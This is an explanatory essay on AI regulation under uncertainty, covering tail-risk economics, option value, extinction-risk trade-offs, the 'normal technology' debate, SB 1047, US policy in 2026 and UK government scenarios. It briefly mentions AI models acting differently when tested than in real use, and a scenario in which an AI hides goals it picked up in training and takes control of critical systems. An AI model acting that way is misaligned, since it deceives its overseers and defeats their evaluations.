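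He did not want governments to do that. To avoid it, he put a large but finite value on the survival of civilisation, much as agencies put a value on a human life. The analysis then produces an answer, but one that depends heavily on that value. Weitzman (2011) later told his critics that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about their technical form.

The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs very special assumptions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, uses a simplified version to show this. Let c be consumption. Suppose that near zero its probability density shrinks like c^k, so that a small k means a fat tail, and let α measure how strongly people dislike risk, where α is more than 1. The expected loss is finite if

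k + 2 > α

With k = 1.5 and α = 2.5 the loss is finite, but with k = 1 and α = 3.5 it is infinite. The loss is therefore infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

Nordhaus also rejects the assumption that harm grows without limit. If it did, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit Earth. He points out that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, they should not affect a decision about which defences to build. On climate change, he found that evidence from the distant past limits how sensitive temperatures can be to carbon dioxide, and that the distribution of past collapses in consumption did not have fat enough tails for the theorem to apply.

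Later evidence is more mixed. *Testing the dismal theorem* applies a statistical test to estimates of the damage done by carbon emissions. Two of the three climate-economy models tested do not support the theorem, but the third does when it gives the future a lot of weight. A pooled analysis of published estimates gives the theorem qualified support.

There are no comparable data on AI catastrophes, but officials can use a test from Nordhaus. He imagines a building code that keeps houses 100 metres from a fault, based on the worst earthquake expected in a century. Planners then repeat the analysis with rarer and rarer earthquakes. They have a usable answer if the required distance soon stops changing, but not if it keeps rising to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres.

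We can do the same with the invented table by making the catastrophe worse. If the loss with no rule is 100,000 instead of 1,000, licensing becomes the better choice once p passes 0.03% instead of 3.1%. But the threshold between licensing and the ban stays at 53.8%, because licensing still limits the loss to 60. A fat tail therefore strongly favors having some rule, but it doesn't favor a ban over licensing. That changes if licensing leaves some of the extreme loss in place, so the result again depends on how well licensing works.

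### Keeping options open

The analysis so far assumes that the government chooses only once. In practice, it can often wait, learn more and choose again, unless its first choice cannot be undone. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this problem for the development of natural areas. A wild valley can still be dammed later, but nobody can restore it once it is under water. Arrow and Fisher showed that this asymmetry counts in favour of preservation even for a planner who is indifferent to risk, because she may later learn that the valley is more valuable than she thought.

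If we leave out the table's licensing option and assume that p is 5%, having no rule is worth 45 on average and a permanent ban is worth 0, so the government should allow the AI. But if a temporary ban would reveal for certain whether the AI is dangerous, and would reduce the benefits of safe AI by 10, the government has a better option. It would release safe AI for a gain of 90 and keep dangerous AI banned. The temporary ban is therefore worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 on average, which is much better than either alternative.

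This result holds only if two things are true. The government must learn something during the ban, or it will have given up the AI's benefits for nothing. Releasing the AI must also be hard to undo, as it is when a developer publishes a model's weights. If the government could recall a dangerous model before it did any damage, it could release the AI at once and learn from experience.

Sunstein has used this reasoning to argue that governments should pay a premium to avoid irreversible harm, but he also points out that regulation can be irreversible. A factory cannot recover the money it spent on required equipment that turned out to be unnecessary. A ban on AI may break up a research team that nobody can reassemble, and an agency or a protected industry may lobby to keep the ban after the reason for it has gone. In the example, the temporary ban beats having no rule only if the chance that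 a later government would lift the ban on safe AI is above about 53%, since 0.53 × 85.5 is about 45.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) build the value of learning into a model of a whole economy. Each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. No one knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes people more confident that none is coming.

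In their illustration, they assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years. If it struck, half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. With these numbers, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. The best plan is to let the sectors with the least potential damage switch first and the others follow as confidence grows. Adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

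If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, adoption should be slower, taking almost 60 years. This is partly because a more capable technology does more damage. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little. But when the possible damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

Without regulation, firms would switch to the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this by taxing each sector's use of the technology according to the expected damage to everyone else. If it cannot set a separate tax for each sector, it can at least keep the technology out of the sectors where it is most dangerous until a fixed date.

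The 40- and 60-year figures rest on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns equally fast no matter how few sectors use the technology, so they should not be taken as advice. If people mostly discover the dangers of AI by using it, they would learn much less during a long delay. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and suggest that it may justify early trials in a few sectors. They also accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

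### Growth against the risk of extinction

The model of adoption covers harms that society survives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a proportion g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. If v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, people should continue as long as

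δ × v < g

Standard estimates value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. Jones sets g at 10%. If δ is 1%, the cost is 6% and people should continue, but if δ is 2%, the cost is 12% and they should stop at once. He made up both values of δ to show how sharply the answer changes between them.

As people get richer, life becomes more valuable to them, so even at a δ of 1% they should eventually stop. How soon depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, they should continue for 40 years, with consumption rising 55-fold and a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

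Jones also considers a one-time gamble in which people accept a risk of extinction in return for permanently faster growth or even infinite consumption. The table gives the largest risk worth accepting. A higher coefficient of risk aversion means that extra income loses its appeal more quickly. The two cases just described correspond to coefficients of 1 and 2.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
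|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a coefficient of 2, a year of life today is worth 6 units of wellbeing, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. A jump from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of that gain anyway, once future years are discounted, so even infinite consumption is worth only half that risk, or 7.1%.

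Better medicine makes much larger risks acceptable, because it gives people more years of life instead of more things to buy. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI brings medical gains. With a coefficient of 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings no medical gains, but rises from about 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate.

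A 91% risk of extinction is hard to accept, and it follows from Jones's assumption that a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. He also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. A government that could get most of the same medicines a decade later at a fraction of the risk would have no reason to accept the higher risk now.

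*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per head. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. If the risk of extinction from AI is 1% over a decade and spending could remove at most half of it, the optimal spending in Jones's model is 15.8% of GDP a year. If the risk is 0.5%, the optimal spending is 8.3%. These figures exclude any benefit to future generations.

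The exact shares depend on how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody knows. Jones assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk. When he varied his assumptions, spending at least 1% of GDP was justified in most cases, and spending nothing was best only when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. His conclusion that society probably spends too little is therefore much better supported than any particular percentage.

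### Stop, go or wait

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, reduces the comparison of costs to a traffic light. A regulator can make two mistakes, stopping a safe technology or allowing a harmful one. Kaivanto compares their expected costs, which in the notation used here gives the ratio

R = [(1 − p) × cost of wrongly stopping] / [p × cost of wrongly allowing]

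The regulator should stop the technology if R is small enough, let it go ahead if R is large enough, and wait and monitor if R is in between.

In the invented table, wrongly banning the AI means a loss of 100 compared with having no rule, and wrongly allowing it means a loss of 1,000. At a p of 5%, R is 95/50, or 1.9. At 20%, it is 80/200, or 0.4. R equals 1 when p is about 9.1%, where the ban and having no rule have the same expected value.

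The better scientists can tell dangerous technologies from safe ones, the further R must be from 1 before the regulator should act without waiting for their tests. If the tests are no better than chance, waiting for them would not help, so she should stop the technology when R is below 1 and allow it when R is above 1. If the tests are informative, she should act without waiting only when one mistake would be far worse than the other. Kaivanto adds that people who distrust the science will behave as if the tests were worthless. Each group then relies on its own view of which mistake is worse, so some demand a ban and others demand immediate release.

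He uses the model to reconcile the precautionary principle with the "innovation principle", which a European industry group has promoted since 2013. Under the innovation principle, governments should fully assess how their rules would affect innovation. Under the weak form of either principle, regulators should take into account the harm a mistake would do. Under the strongest form of either, they must treat one of the mistakes as too terrible to weigh against anything else, so there is no ratio to calculate.

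A regulator can also change the ratio with a regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tests its product under supervision, for a limited time and on a limited number of people. These limits keep the possible harm small enough for waiting and monitoring to make sense while both sides learn. However, in the September 2025 revision of the paper, Kaivanto concludes that sandboxes suit general-purpose AI models badly, because such models have so many uses that nobody can credibly estimate the cost of a mistake. A regulator could still use a sandbox for an AI tool that screens job applicants, but the gravest risks come from general-purpose models.

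## Wait for evidence of harm and build resilience

Kaivanto's regulator waits only when wrongly stopping a technology and wrongly allowing it seem about equally bad, but many critics of early AI regulation want waiting to be the default. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute in Washington, and Bronwyn Howell, who studies regulation at Victoria University of Wellington, think the law should respond to demonstrated harm and otherwise leave developers free to experiment. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also distrust early restrictions, but they want governments to strengthen society's defences in the meantime, which requires laws and public money.

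### Permissionless innovation

Thierer's default is "permissionless innovation", which means people may build and release a technology without first asking a regulator. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes the view this way: experiments should go ahead unless the technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and narrow laws should deal with particular abuses. Thierer, O'Sullivan and Russell make this the starting point for AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*. As Winter and Bullock describe the position in *Radical Optionality*, the government would mostly enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself through non-binding guidance.

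Thierer's main reason for waiting is that if lawmakers treat hypothetical worst cases as the norm, "a whole host of good case scenarios can never come about", as he warns in R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*. People can easily imagine how a new technology might go wrong, but nobody has thought of many of its benefits yet. He also thinks that AI companies want regulation to protect them from competitors. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) adds that rules pile up like sediment in a harbour, an image borrowed from Philip Howard of the group Common Good, until people concentrate on avoiding mistakes and stop learning from them.

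This approach depends on which threats count as "concrete" and "near-term". In 2025, developers said they could not rule out their models helping novices make biological weapons. A biosecurity official might have called that threat concrete, while Thierer might have called it hypothetical. A distant threat can also become near-term while a legislature is still drafting the narrow law meant to address it.

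### Rules for harms that nobody can foresee

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) argues that a safety rule prevents a harm only if the people writing it know which harm to look for. With a new medicine, one company controls production, the people at risk are the people who take it, and trials show which doses are safe. None of this holds for a general-purpose AI model, which may have abilities its developer never tested and which other firms build into products the developer never sees. Howell concludes that risk-management rules cannot prevent such harms and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She would write rules for particular uses of AI and rely on insurance and other forms of redress when something goes wrong. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) applies the same reasoning to the EU's AI Act,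 whose risk categories suit older, narrower AI better than generative models.

She also thinks that bad rules can make people less safe. In the interview *Regulating AI*, Pethokoukis and Howell (2024) discuss the early rule that a man with a flag had to walk in front of a car. Lawmakers were thinking of runaway horses, although a car was easier to control. Pedestrians learned to watch for the flag instead of the car, so they were unprepared when the flags disappeared. An AI law that guards against the wrong danger could similarly give people a false sense of security.

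Howell points out in the same interview that researchers at Stanford counted only 123 AI incidents in 2023, a tiny number given how many people used AI. That count is weak evidence about worst cases. The best-known database of incidents draws on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't report, and a low rate of ordinary accidents is little help in judging the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Her broader argument is stronger, but it applies to harms that nobody can name, and officials can already name some of the gravest ones and test for them, though imperfectly.

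### Why California's governor vetoed SB 1047

Both kinds of objection came up in the debate over SB 1047, the California bill that Tokson supported. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable harms. In August 2024, Zoe Lofgren and seven other Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. They argued that the science of testing for such dangers was still immature, so the bill would hold developers to standards that did not yet exist. They also thought it focused on extreme scenarios and neglected current harms, such as discrimination and non-consensual deepfakes. Finally, they thought it would discourage developers from publishing their models.

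Newsom raised a different objection in his September veto message. He wrote that the bill singled out models by cost and size, although a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. Like Howell, he feared the bill would create a false sense of security. But he rejected waiting for a major catastrophe before acting, so his veto only partly fits this position. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It restricts developers much less than the vetoed bill would have, and it gives the state some of the evidence it lacked in 2024.

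### AI as normal technology

Tokson was answering an essay in AI Snake Oil by Narayanan and Kapoor, who later set out their view in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count even important technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal. They call AI normal because they think people can control it without drastic policies and that it will transform the economy over decades, slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

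They argue that better AI methods change little until firms turn them into products and people reorganise their work around them. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Where mistakes are serious, safety slows adoption further. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them make unlimited mistakes on real roads. Test results can also be misleading. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis.

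Narayanan and Kapoor add that the availability of AI tools is a poor guide to how much people use them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, and models have improved enormously since. They would reply that METR's time horizons measure progress in methods, which can be very fast without speeding up the rest of the process.

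In *AI is not normal technology*, one critic accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The critic thinks some policies proposed by people who see AI as normal technology may still be right, because it would be too dangerous for a country facing a truly abnormal technology to slow down its defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge a more important limit on their argument. Slow adoption protects society from sudden job losses but not from criminals, who can use a new model on the day it comes out without reorganising anything. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they say their case on misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability, and on how well society prepares.

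### How they rank policies when experts disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts will ever agree about catastrophic AI risk, and they reject expected-value calculations because they think the probabilities have no sound basis. They also doubt that governments can compromise between preparing for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and treating AI as a normal technology. Restricting powerful AI to a few organizations that governments can monitor may be safest in the first case, but it makes the more likely dangers worse in the second. They therefore prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their own assumptions are wrong.

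| Policy | Examples | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society in general | Protect the free press and labour markets | Helps | Helps |
| Build knowledge and capacity | Fund research on risks, require transparency, hire technical experts | Helps | Helps |
| Prepare specific defences | Early warnings, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
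| Spread access and control | Open models, competition, several regulators | Helps | May make AI harder to control |
| Restrict access | Licences to build AI, bans on open models | Makes risks worse | May help |

They hope people on all sides can accept the policies in the first three rows. They would pursue the fourth cautiously, ready to change course, and they reject the fifth, with limited exceptions. They also judge every policy by whether it produces evidence. For instance, an open model is easier for outside researchers to study, but a company can monitor misuse more easily when a model runs only on its own servers.

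The ranking also depends on freedom. In their view, a liberal state should not restrict people on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject, and they report that this worried many scholars who opposed SB 1047. The 2026 essay proposes a sliding scale, in which a restriction needs a stronger justification if it responds to anticipated harm, if it burdens people who would not cause the harm, or if the executive imposes it outside the normal democratic process. By this standard, they regard voluntary testing before release as fairly mild and export controls on chips as modest, but think licensing every new model would need strong justification.

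### Why restricting access could make society more fragile

Narayanan and Kapoor call attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI "nonproliferation", after the treaties on nuclear weapons. Those treaties are hard to enforce even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is difficult to make. AI has no such bottleneck, because many organisations publish their methods, training gets cheaper, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government serious about enforcement would have to keep adding controls, first on published models, then on access to companies' servers and perhaps on the movement of researchers.

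They worry more about what happens when the controls fail. If a country relies on keeping a dangerous model secret and somebody steals the weights, it has no other defence. If thousands of products depend on the same few permitted models, a flaw in one model affects every product that uses it, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Windows. And if only a few companies may build the best models, only their employees can study them closely for dangers.

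The argument shows that restriction is a poor substitute for other defences, but not that it weakens them. A government can license developers and pay for better hospital security in the same budget. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restrictions draw attention away from everything else. They offer little evidence for this political claim, though it may be true of some governments.

### A worked case: AI-assisted cyberattack

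If a new model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, a policy of resilience would call for a different response than a policy aimed at the worst case.

| Stage | What a resilience policy funds | What a worst-case policy restricts | How they fit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing the model | Early access for defenders | Any release without approval, and all publication of weights | Agree on a head start for defenders, conflict over open models |
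| Finding flaws | AI-assisted tests of schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws | The model's ability to find flaws | Conflict, because defenders need that ability |
| Fixing flaws | Faster patching, safer browsers, staff training | Nothing | No conflict |
| Spotting attacks | Shared early warnings and incident reports | Anonymous use of powerful models | Mostly agree |

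The conflict arises because finding a flaw to fix it takes the same skill as finding it to exploit it. A model that refuses to look for flaws is useless to a hospital's security team, while a determined attacker can use another model. Models also lack the context to tell good uses from bad. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor trust email filters more than training models to refuse.

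The two policies might also help each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model can find 600 serious flaws in a hospital network's software, and the staff can fix 100 a month. If everybody gets the model on the same day, attackers find all 600 still open. If the hospital gets it three months before the attackers do, 300 remain, and if a grant has also doubled the speed of repair, none remain. But if the government keeps the model from the hospital as well, all 600 remain after three months. A restriction therefore helps only to the extent that defenders fix flaws while it lasts.

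History gives some support to the case for resilience. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws far faster than people can. Defenders ended up benefiting greatly, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such changes were painful. When the first internet worms appeared, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

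In April 2026 Anthropic tried something close to the policy both sides agree on. It held back Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) reports that the partners included Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia. Kapoor and Narayanan call such programmes important but insufficient, because the schools, hospitals and small agencies at greatest risk have few people to fix the flaws. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that limiting access this way also concentrates control over AI. Despite the programme, AI-assisted attacks rose markedly that autumn, which at least shows that giving large companies a head start did not protect everyone else.

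Resilience is hard to build in practice, mainly because so many people have to act. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and utilities have to change how they work, whereas a president can restrict a handful of AI companies with one order. Waiting for evidence is easier than building defences, but Kapoor and Narayanan recommend doing both. They admit that the US government has done little so far to build resilience and is not known for being good at this kind of task.

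### Harm that nobody recovers from

Resilience does not help against human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, because nobody would recover from either. Liability and insurance fail at even lower levels of harm. A company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little extra reason to guard against the largest disasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor first reply that resilience also includes making harm less likely after a shock. If someone leaks a model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen, the leak is a shock, but nobody has been hurt yet. Laboratories that screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials may still stop the attack, whether the terrorist learned the method from an AI model or a textbook. This is a good answer for biological weapons, provided governments build the defences before the leak.

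The case for waiting for evidence and building resilience is less convincing for loss of control. *AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against its developers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. The paper argues that organisations will trust AI with important decisions only after it has behaved well in less important ones. For example, they would not give more serious work to a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly. The paper also treats deception by AI as an engineering problem and predicts that better AI will help people detect it. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so good behaviour in a trial is weaker evidence than this approach requires.

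They also want governments to be ready to change course on open models and competition if AI stops looking like a normal technology. That works for funding and competition rules, which a later government can reverse, but not for a published model, because nobody can recall the weights. Their own preference for policies that survive a mistaken assumption therefore seems to count against open release of the most capable models, and in favour of nearly everything else they recommend.

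### How Washington argued the position in late 2026

The US administration made the case for waiting more bluntly. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", which left him isolated even compared with China's leader. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" and left safety to the developers (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

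When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace that month, Sacks told them to slow down by themselves. He opposed both a government approval system and an antitrust exemption that would let the companies agree on a pace together. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that product liability and market pressure already discipline them. The EU will also rely on liability. From 9 December 2026, it will treat software as a product whose maker can owe compensation without being at fault. But the EU also has the AI Act, whereas Sacks wants liability instead of an approval process.

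He also disputes the companies' motives. After AI leaders again asked for strict limits, he dismissed a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "regulatory capture", meaning that a company uses regulation to protect itself from competitors. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the plan included outside audits and a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model helps build the next one. Howell and Thierer give good reasons to watch for such effects, since large firms can afford compliance more easily than small ones. But a company can profit from a rule that also prevents a disaster, so the accusation does not settle whether the danger is real.

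Sacks also argues for a hands-off approach because of competition with China. In July, he cited the Chinese model Kimi K3, which had beaten leading American systems on several tests (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). The result supports his claim that the United States could lose its lead through delay. It equally supports Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that restrictions gain only a few months, which they see as a reason to spend heavily on defence in the meantime.

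The administration was less hands-off in practice than in its arguments. In June it used export-control powers to order Anthropic to limit Mythos 5 and a public version of the model to US citizens, according to BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026). In July a White House adviser promised there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Later that month, sources in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) said the White House was deciding which companies could use the newest models, though an official denied that the White House approved releases. The report also describes a new clearinghouse in which government and industry share information about software flaws.

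The clearinghouse is the kind of defence Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. The access orders are close to what they warn against, because the executive branch imposed them on companies without new legislation and in anticipation of harm. Officials were still divided in September, when Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) described almost daily meetings about possible guardrails. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it. Outside experts therefore could not check what evidence of danger the government was looking for.

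## Choose policies that hold up across many futures

Narayanan and Kapoor compare policies in two futures and prefer those that help in both. Scenario planners and analysts of deep uncertainty do the same more systematically and with more futures. They look for the conditions in which a policy would fail and then try to fix the policy, instead of trying to work out which future is most likely.

### From Herman Kahn to government foresight

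Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, was one of the first people to combine detailed forecasts with imaginative accounts written as if by people living in the future. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, report that he called these accounts "scenarios" after nearby Hollywood studios had replaced that word with "screenplay". In the early 1970s planners at the oil company Shell, among them Pierre Wack, used scenarios to make managers think about a sudden rise in oil prices. When prices soared in 1973, the managers had at least considered what they would do.

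RAND researchers had also developed a rival approach in the 1950s, the Delphi method. Experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds until they more or less agree. A 1964 Delphi panel made eight specific projections for 2000, including mining on the Moon and regional weather control, and seven were wrong. Lempert and colleagues do not blame the experts, because some things are unpredictable however much people know about them and however closely they agree.

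Many governments now run foresight exercises, in which officials, scientists and business people discuss trends and how to influence them. These meetings can produce several views of the future. But according to Lempert and colleagues, when participants have to recommend something, they usually settle on one or a few forecasts, so their advice no longer reflects the uncertainty.

### How the UK got from 32 futures to five

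The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, wrote a set of AI scenarios in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that November. It consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates that set, explains the method in four stages.

The office first chose five "critical uncertainties", factors that are both very important and very uncertain. They were how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. The office then gave each uncertainty two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030. For example, a few companies might control all the best models, or anyone might be able to use them. This gave 32 combinations of outcomes.

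To shorten the list, the office used morphological analysis, a technique for sorting through combinations of factors that nobody can quantify. The analyst pairs each outcome with every outcome of the other uncertainties, giving 40 pairs here, and asks whether both could be true in the same world. If not, the analyst removes every combination that contains the pair. Suppose the experts had decided that very weak AI could not also be in use everywhere. Eight of the 32 combinations contain that pair, so this judgement would remove a quarter of the futures.

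After this stage, 13 combinations remained. Experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative, and the office turned each into a full narrative.

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) scores each narrative from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, and several scores fall between the extremes. The office assumed that the UK government would do nothing new, so that departments could test their own policies against each future. It deliberately left out any future that was mostly benign. It acknowledged that it had worked quickly for the summit and might have missed some evidence. The document is dated January 2024 but came out only in April 2025, when the scenarios were already becoming outdated.

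### The June 2026 update

The office published the new set on 15 June 2026, after working with the science ministry and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Firms can use AI widely without dismissing many people, so the office separated job losses from adoption, which brought the number of uncertainties to six. These allow 64 combinations, but the office revised the 2023 scenarios instead of starting again from all 64.

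| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows, and AI disrupts less than people expected | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but cheap open models spread and attackers outpace defenders | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but people stay in charge and allies share safety standards | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
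| Transformation Economy | Similar AI replaces many office workers, and the profits go abroad | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | AI beats experts at almost everything, hides its goals and controls critical systems | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative, so a capability score of 1 still means AI much better than today's. The office gives no likelihoods and again assumes no UK policy response. It expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, or to begin as one and turn into another.

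The biggest change since 2023 is in safety. The 2023 scenario most like Take-Off, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", scored 4 out of 5 for safety, and the worry was that one system had become too general for anyone to test fully. Take-Off scores 1 because its leading AI picked up hidden goals in training without its developers noticing. The office also raised adoption from 3 to 5 in the scenario about mass job losses, since those losses would only happen if most firms used AI. Augmented Growth is a new, mostly favourable scenario of a kind the first version lacked.

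Part of the update may already be dated. In its two middle scenarios, current trends continue, and by 2030 AI can complete software and similar tasks that would take a person a month or longer. The Government Office for Science cited METR's older, slower estimate of how fast time horizons grow. At the latest rate, AI would reach software tasks of that length in 2027. This does not refute the scenarios because, as the office rightly warns, such tasks are a poor guide to messier work. But a department that treats the scenarios as a continuation of current trends should check which growth rate it is assuming.

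The office reports that departments across government regularly ask for the first set and have used it to stress-test policies. It recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress testing, they ask how a policy would do in each scenario and what would have to change for it to succeed. In the third, they test a plan against shocks, such as safety checks that fail because nobody can evaluate a very general model in all its uses.

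The health department's exercise is the most detailed example. Its officials assumed AI would be advanced, so they used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. They extended each scenario further into the future and asked what it would mean for patients, staff and the care system. Then they interviewed clinicians, regulators and academics to check whether the results were credible. The case study describes how the department built its scenarios but doesn't mention any policy the department changed afterwards, so it is weak evidence that the exercise improved any decisions.

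### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues would consider five scenarios far too few. They think any small number of stories about the long-term future is bound to be wrong, and this objection would apply even more strongly to a single detailed story such as AI 2027. Their method, robust decision making, uses a computer to generate hundreds to millions of futures, in the hope that at least one will be close enough to what happens.

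The analyst starts by listing four things, which the method labels with letters:

- X, the uncertainties that the decision-maker cannot control
- L, the policy levers, or actions available now
- R, the relationships that determine how actions and uncertainties lead to results
- M, the measures by which different people would judge those results

The computer then calculates how well each policy does in each future and displays the results as a map. People look for areas of the map where a policy does badly and suggest improvements. The computer searches for futures in which the improved policy fails, and the cycle repeats. The goal is a robust policy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures and by the standards of people who want different things. It may not be the best policy in any single future.

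Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century, with RAND experts standing in for people on different sides of the debate. They began with fixed strategies that ranged from staying the course to a crash effort, and none was robust. Strategies that set a goal and could adjust later did better, and one with a "safety valve" did best. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes the safety valve as a mechanism to ensure that emissions fall without the cuts costing too much. The team then looked for the futures in which the safety valve did worst.

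Lempert (2019) warns in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that seeking predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, when the world is changing fast. But his method still requires some prediction, because the computer needs at least one model of how policies affect outcomes. For the gravest AI risks, nobody has a model that others would accept. No one can yet calculate how much a licensing scheme would reduce the chance of losing control of an AI system in the way that an engineer can calculate how much water a higher wall will hold back.

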